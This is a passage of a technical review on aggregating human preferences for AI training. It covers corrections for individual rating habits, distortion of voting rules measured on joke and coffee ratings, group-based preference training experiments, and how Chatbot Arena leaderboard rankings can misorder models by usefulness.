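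Averaging doesn't remove systematic differences in how people use a scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured these differences in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored AI answers from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a shared reward model on pooled preferences, then described each person's scores with a line:

score = slope × reward + offset + error

The offset is how high a person's scores are in general, and the slope is how much they rise with the reward. Estimates from a few scores are unreliable, so Raj moved each person's slope and offset toward the population average. The less data a person supplied, the further their estimates moved.

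| Method | Typical error in predicting a new score, in points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment for the rating scale | 27.1 |
| One line for everybody | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each of 1,394 people | 23.7 |
| Separate lines moved toward the average | 23.3 |

The last method reduces the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for everybody. The reduction was 7.6% when Raj predicted later scores from earlier ones, and 9.7% on a separate dataset of harm ratings. The method beats the shared line once a person has given about five scores. Demographic groups were a poor substitute for individual data, because each recorded trait explained less than 2% of the variation in slopes or offsets.

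Most of the gain came from correcting the offsets, which on its own reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. If the same people score every output, offsets don't affect which one has the highest average. They matter when different people score different outputs, because an output can then get a high average just by having generous raters.

Slopes are harder to interpret because scores alone don't show why a person's slope is low. The person may avoid the ends of the scale, care little about the differences, or disagree with the reward model about what is good. Giving everyone the same slope would correct for the first, but it would also erase real differences in what people have at stake.

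The correction also leaves the order of outputs unchanged whenever a person's slope is positive, so it didn't improve how accurately the model predicted which of two answers people preferred. It did improve the Bradley-Terry fit, which also depends on the size of the gap, by 5.7% on average. But the median improvement was close to zero, and a minority of users accounted for the gain. The correction reduced prediction error for 72% of people and increased it for 28%. Raj warns that it can pull people with unusual views, especially those who supplied few scores, too close to the average.

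Recalculating the training labels from the corrected rewards had a larger effect. When Raj retrained Mistral-7B on the new labels, its accuracy on new users' preferences rose by an average of 13 percentage points across seven runs. A single run with Llama-3-8B gained 9 points. On MultiPref, which records ordered categories rather than scores, correcting for individual raters reduced the prediction error by only 0.5%.

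### Which question for which goal

If a few people may have far more at stake than the rest, the developer should ask for utilities in an open-ended unit, because the guarantee then doesn't depend on limiting those stakes. Each person could give two numbers, one for the best output on a short list and one for the worst, which would reveal both strong support and serious harm. Asking everyone to value a few of the same outputs as well would help the developer see who uses larger numbers in general, but not whether those people care more.

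A developer who mainly wants to avoid unequal outcomes can start by linking the comparisons made by the same evaluator, which requires no new kind of question. For personalization, asking evaluators to pick the best of three outputs shows which tastes go together, and about five scores per person are enough to begin correcting for rating habits.

The case for approvals and marks of strong preference is weaker. Their proven improvements are modest for long lists, and the metric guarantees assume distances that don't fit cases such as the peanut allergy. Marks are still worth using when developers already collect them. Response times are worth recording for short outputs, but until someone shows that they work for long ones, developers shouldn't rely on them to decide whose preferences are stronger.

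## How large the loss is on real and simulated ratings

Extra questions to evaluators are worth the trouble only if a choice based on comparisons alone would lose much without them. The worst cases in the theorems need unusual populations, such as one in which a few people care intensely and everyone else is nearly indifferent. Real evaluators may be nothing like that. To find out, researchers start from data in which people gave each option a number:

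1. They treat the ratings as utilities, usually with the lowest possible rating as zero.
2. They turn each person's ratings into a ranking or a single comparison, and give the method only that.
3. The method picks an output or a lottery.
4. They use the ratings, preferably those of people the method never learned from, to compare the average utility of this choice with the best available.

This gives the actual loss for one population instead of a maximum over all populations that fit the data.

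### Jokes and random numbers

*Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) uses Jester, a dataset of jokes that 70,000 people rated from −10 to 10. The researchers took the eight jokes with the most ratings and drew 1,000 samples of 100 users each. They added 10 to every rating and rescaled each user's ratings to add up to 1. They also generated artificial utilities from three distributions: one in which all values are equally likely, one in which most are near 0 or 1, and one in which most are small.

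| Average loss, eight options | Jokes | All values equally likely | Mostly near 0 or 1 | Mostly small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1.007 | 1.006 | 1.029 | 1.018 |
| Harmonic points, top scorer wins | 1.017 | 1.019 | 1.050 | 1.013 |
| Plurality | 1.049 | 1.038 | 1.086 | 1.032 |
| A random user's favorite | 1.135 | 1.079 | 1.140 | 1.118 |
| Lottery by harmonic points | 1.156 | 1.085 | 1.147 | 1.131 |
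| Harmonic rule (half the time a uniform draw) | 1.166 | 1.087 | 1.150 | 1.134 |

This is almost the reverse of how the rules rank by worst-case guarantee. Borda's loss is unbounded in the worst case under unit-sum, yet it lost less than 1% on the jokes. The harmonic rule has one of the best guarantees but did worst. The paper's explanation is that people largely agree about the jokes, so always picking a popular one is safe, while a lottery such as the harmonic rule still gives some probability to jokes that few people like.

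The losses are also small because even a random pick would have lost little. The last two rows imply that a uniform draw would have lost a factor of only about 1.18 on the jokes. Borda achieved about 95% of the possible improvement over that draw, and plurality about 69%. The possible improvement is even smaller on the artificial data. If 100 people's utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each option's average is typically within 0.03 of 0.5, so the best of eight is only about 8% better than a random pick, and no rule could have done badly.

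Some theorists now judge methods by their average performance. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) assumes that utilities are independent draws from one distribution and looks for voting rules with a low expected loss whatever that distribution is. In *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms*, Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen (2026) assign items to people from their rankings, assuming that every item is equally likely to be a given person's favorite. The expected loss is at most a factor of 1.58, while the worst-case loss grows with the square root of the number of people, even if everyone's values add up to the same total. This result doesn't carry over to choosing one output for everybody, because it relies on being able to give each person a different item.

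### Rankings that come without ratings

Most collections of rankings include no ratings, so nobody can compute the actual loss. The linear program in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* instead computes the largest loss possible for a given set of rankings under the unit-sum assumption.

The worst-case loss for a particular set of rankings can be far below the general worst case. Suppose 90 of 100 evaluators rank three outputs A, B, C and the other ten rank them B, A, C. If the developer picks A, the worst case is that the 90 are indifferent and the ten care only about B. A's average value is then 0.3 and B's is 0.4, so the developer loses a factor of 1.33. When evaluators disagree more, the best fixed-choice scoring rule for three outputs can lose a factor of 5.5.

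Ebadian and colleagues ran the program on 7,742 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and on synthetic rankings of up to 60 options by 1,000 voters. They published only the running times, which were under a minute for 99% of the real sets. The program is therefore fast enough to calculate how large the loss could be on real rankings, but nobody seems to have published those figures yet.

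### Four coffees and six answers

The most direct test of preference training comes from Brodkey and colleagues, who compared NLHF with GLHF, their group-based method, in two studies.

The first experiment used the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. The researchers set aside 375 people to help choose groups and kept 3,369 for the experiment. The groups were the whole population, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. Each person in the training data supplied one comparison. The higher-rated coffee always won, and a coin toss settled ties. The researchers trained on 90% of the people, measured utility on the rest, and repeated this for 100 splits of the data.

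In the second study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated four correct and two false answers to "Why is the sky blue?" It played sixteen personas who differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. The researchers combined the ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents, after again setting some aside to choose groups.

In both studies the reference policy was a uniform lottery and the KL budget was 0.5. That budget lets a policy give one coffee a probability of at most 73%, or one answer 61%. The researchers compared each group's average utility with what the group would get from its own best lottery within the budget, and recorded the loss of the worst-off group:

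| Loss of the worst-off group | Coffee, no errors | Coffee, β = 4 | Answers, no errors | Answers, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| The same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Untrained uniform lottery | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

When comparisons contain no errors, D(β) is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee for NLHF or GLHF. Yet NLHF's loss for the coffee drinkers as a whole was only 1.005, so for these people and these four coffees, comparisons were enough to find almost the best lottery on average. GLHF's loss was 0.992, slightly better than the best single lottery, because it can serve different coffees to different people.

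No policy within the budget picks any coffee with more than 73% probability, and the uniform lottery picks each of the four with 25%. This guarantees that no such policy can average more than 2.9 times as much as the uniform lottery. The actual ratio for the worst-off group was 1.12, far below that limit.

### Why training left some groups worse off

NLHF and the version of GLHF without groups both raised average utility in the coffee study but lowered it for several groups. For example, suppose 80 people give one coffee a utility of 0.8 and another 0.4, while 20 people give the first 0.3 and the second 0.7. Serving each coffee with equal probability gives an average utility of 0.58 overall and 0.5 for the smaller group. Always serving the first coffee raises the overall average to 0.70 but lowers the smaller group's to 0.3.

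The coffee data fit this pattern. Among the people set aside at the start, the preferences of older drinkers, women and those with less expertise ran opposite to the population's across the six pairs of coffees. When Brodkey and colleagues relaxed NLHF's budget from 0.05 to 1, the loss fell for the whole population but rose for these three groups. The tighter budget had kept their losses lower only because it kept the policy close to an equal draw among the coffees.

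With the answers about the sky, population-wide training also helped the worst-off group. The uniform lottery gives a third of its probability to the two false answers, which the personas rarely liked best, so moving away from them benefits nearly everyone, whatever their taste in prose. Population-wide training is therefore less risky when it mainly removes outputs that everyone dislikes than when the remaining choices are a matter of taste.

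These figures probably overstate how badly a typical group fares. The researchers chose several groups because their preferences differed from the population's, and they had explored the coffee data before choosing. A test set also contains only about 48 people aged 45 or over. The researchers compute the best lottery for this age group from those same people's ratings, so even a policy ideal for all older drinkers would usually show some loss.

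The second study's design favors GLHF because the researchers shuffled the ratings for each answer among artificial respondents with the same persona. This removed any consistent differences in taste within a persona, leaving only those linked to the four traits, three of which the group labels reveal. Real users' tastes also vary for reasons that no account setting records, so knowing their groups would help less.

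### What errors in the comparisons did

In theory, a smaller β gives a better guarantee because win rates then contain more information about strength of preference. In these experiments, more noise often made the outcome worse. The researchers also ran GLHF with pairs drawn uniformly at random, using the same data and several values of β:

| | Coffee | Answers | Bound with unlimited comparisons |
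|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| β = 4 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 2.07 |
| No errors | 1.09 | 1.10 | None |

At β = 0.5, the guarantee is nearly perfect, but the answer study had only about 1,350 training comparisons spread over 15 pairs, too few to learn much from nearly random choices. For a developer with limited data, reducing evaluators' errors may matter more than preserving the information in those errors. The opposite could be true with millions of comparisons or if people's stakes are very unequal.

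Choosing which pairs to show also reduced the number of comparisons needed. In the answer study without errors, drawing one answer in each pair from GLHF's current policy let it do as well with 674 comparisons as with the full set of random pairs.

### Leaderboards

Leaderboards use comparisons to choose among whole models. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, now fits a Bradley-Terry model that gives old and new votes equal weight, then converts the results to the Elo scale used in chess. Gölz and colleagues call a model's average utility over random users and prompts its "usability". The top-ranked model may not have the highest usability, because a vote counts the same no matter how much the two outputs differ in utility to the voter.

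Suppose Model P writes slightly better prose than Model Q on 70% of prompts, where P's utility is 0.8 and Q's is 0.7. On the other 30%, users want working code. Q provides it, for a utility of 1, while P's code fails, for a utility of 0.1. Q's average utility is 0.79 and P's is 0.59, but P wins 70% of votes if users always pick the answer they prefer. P still wins 51% when β is 10. Q wins a majority only when votes are noisier, with 56% at β = 5.

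The order also depends on how often each pair of models meets, even when the voters' preferences stay the same. Suppose three models form the circle of majorities from earlier, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. If all pairs meet equally often, Y ranks first. If Y and Z hardly ever meet, the fit relies on the other two results and ranks Z first. If X and Z hardly ever meet, X ranks first.

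Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Some companies also tested many versions in private and published only the best result. This can raise a company's score by luck alone, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a single score per model distorts the results. It uses 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, to compare how often related models beat each other with the rates their scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

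Across the data, the log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as their scores implied, relative to unrelated models. For models of different sizes from the same generation, the factor was 1.26. The researchers attribute this to similar models giving similar answers, which leaves voters to compare the few details that differ. A smaller set of votes on newer models, from April to July 2025, showed an effect in the same direction.

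This is a problem when inferring utility from win rates. If β is higher for similar outputs, a lopsided vote between two versions of a model exaggerates the improvement. A developer who assumed a single β would overstate it by about 37%. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that RLHF could have the same problem, because it often compares two outputs from the same model.

Correcting for related models barely changed the ranking itself, and methods that allow circular majorities predicted new votes hardly any better than ordinary scores. Cycles like the one among X, Y and Z therefore seem to be rare or weak on Arena. The order is less certain when models score close together, since *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing a few votes can change which models are at the top.

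A ranking by votes can be stable and still order models wrongly by usability, and Arena's votes can't show whether it does. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Arena fixes the scale by assigning an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114, so the ratio between two scores is meaningless. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that voters can mark both answers as bad, which gives some indication of where zero lies, and that each vote is labeled by language and type of task. A leaderboard could use these votes and labels to report how often each model fails, and on which tasks, alongside its overall score.

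### What the ratings can't capture

The losses on jokes and coffee are low because the ratings used scales with a fixed top and bottom, which hide the unequal stakes that cause the worst theoretical losses. Suppose people rate the two answers about combining medicines from 1 to 5. Those who like brevity give the short answer a 4 and the detailed one a 3. Those who take the medicines give the short answer a 1 and the detailed one a 5. If the groups are equal in size and the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the short answer averages 0.375 and the detailed one 0.75. Choosing the short answer then appears to lose a factor of 2, although we assumed at the start that the real factor was 1,000.

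The measured loss also depends on how much the lowest rating is worth. If a group's best lottery averages 0.60 and the policy gives it 0.47, the loss is 1.28. If a rating of 2 on a five-point scale is treated as worthless, rather than a rating of 1, both figures fall by 0.25 and the loss rises to 1.59. Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and their assumption that a one-point difference is worth the same to everyone.

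Choosing among four coffees, six answers or eight jokes is also unlike the choice a language model faces. The model has practically unlimited candidates, and its training has to generalize across prompts with very different stakes. No published study appears to have measured the loss in a deployed model. The main obstacle is that the loss is measured against the best policy within the model's KL budget, and nobody knows that policy for a real model.

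A developer could still establish a minimum for the loss by training a second policy directly on users' ratings under the same budget, then asking new users to rate outputs from both. If the second policy averaged 0.66 and the deployed one 0.60, the deployed policy's loss would be at least 0.66/0.60 = 1.1.
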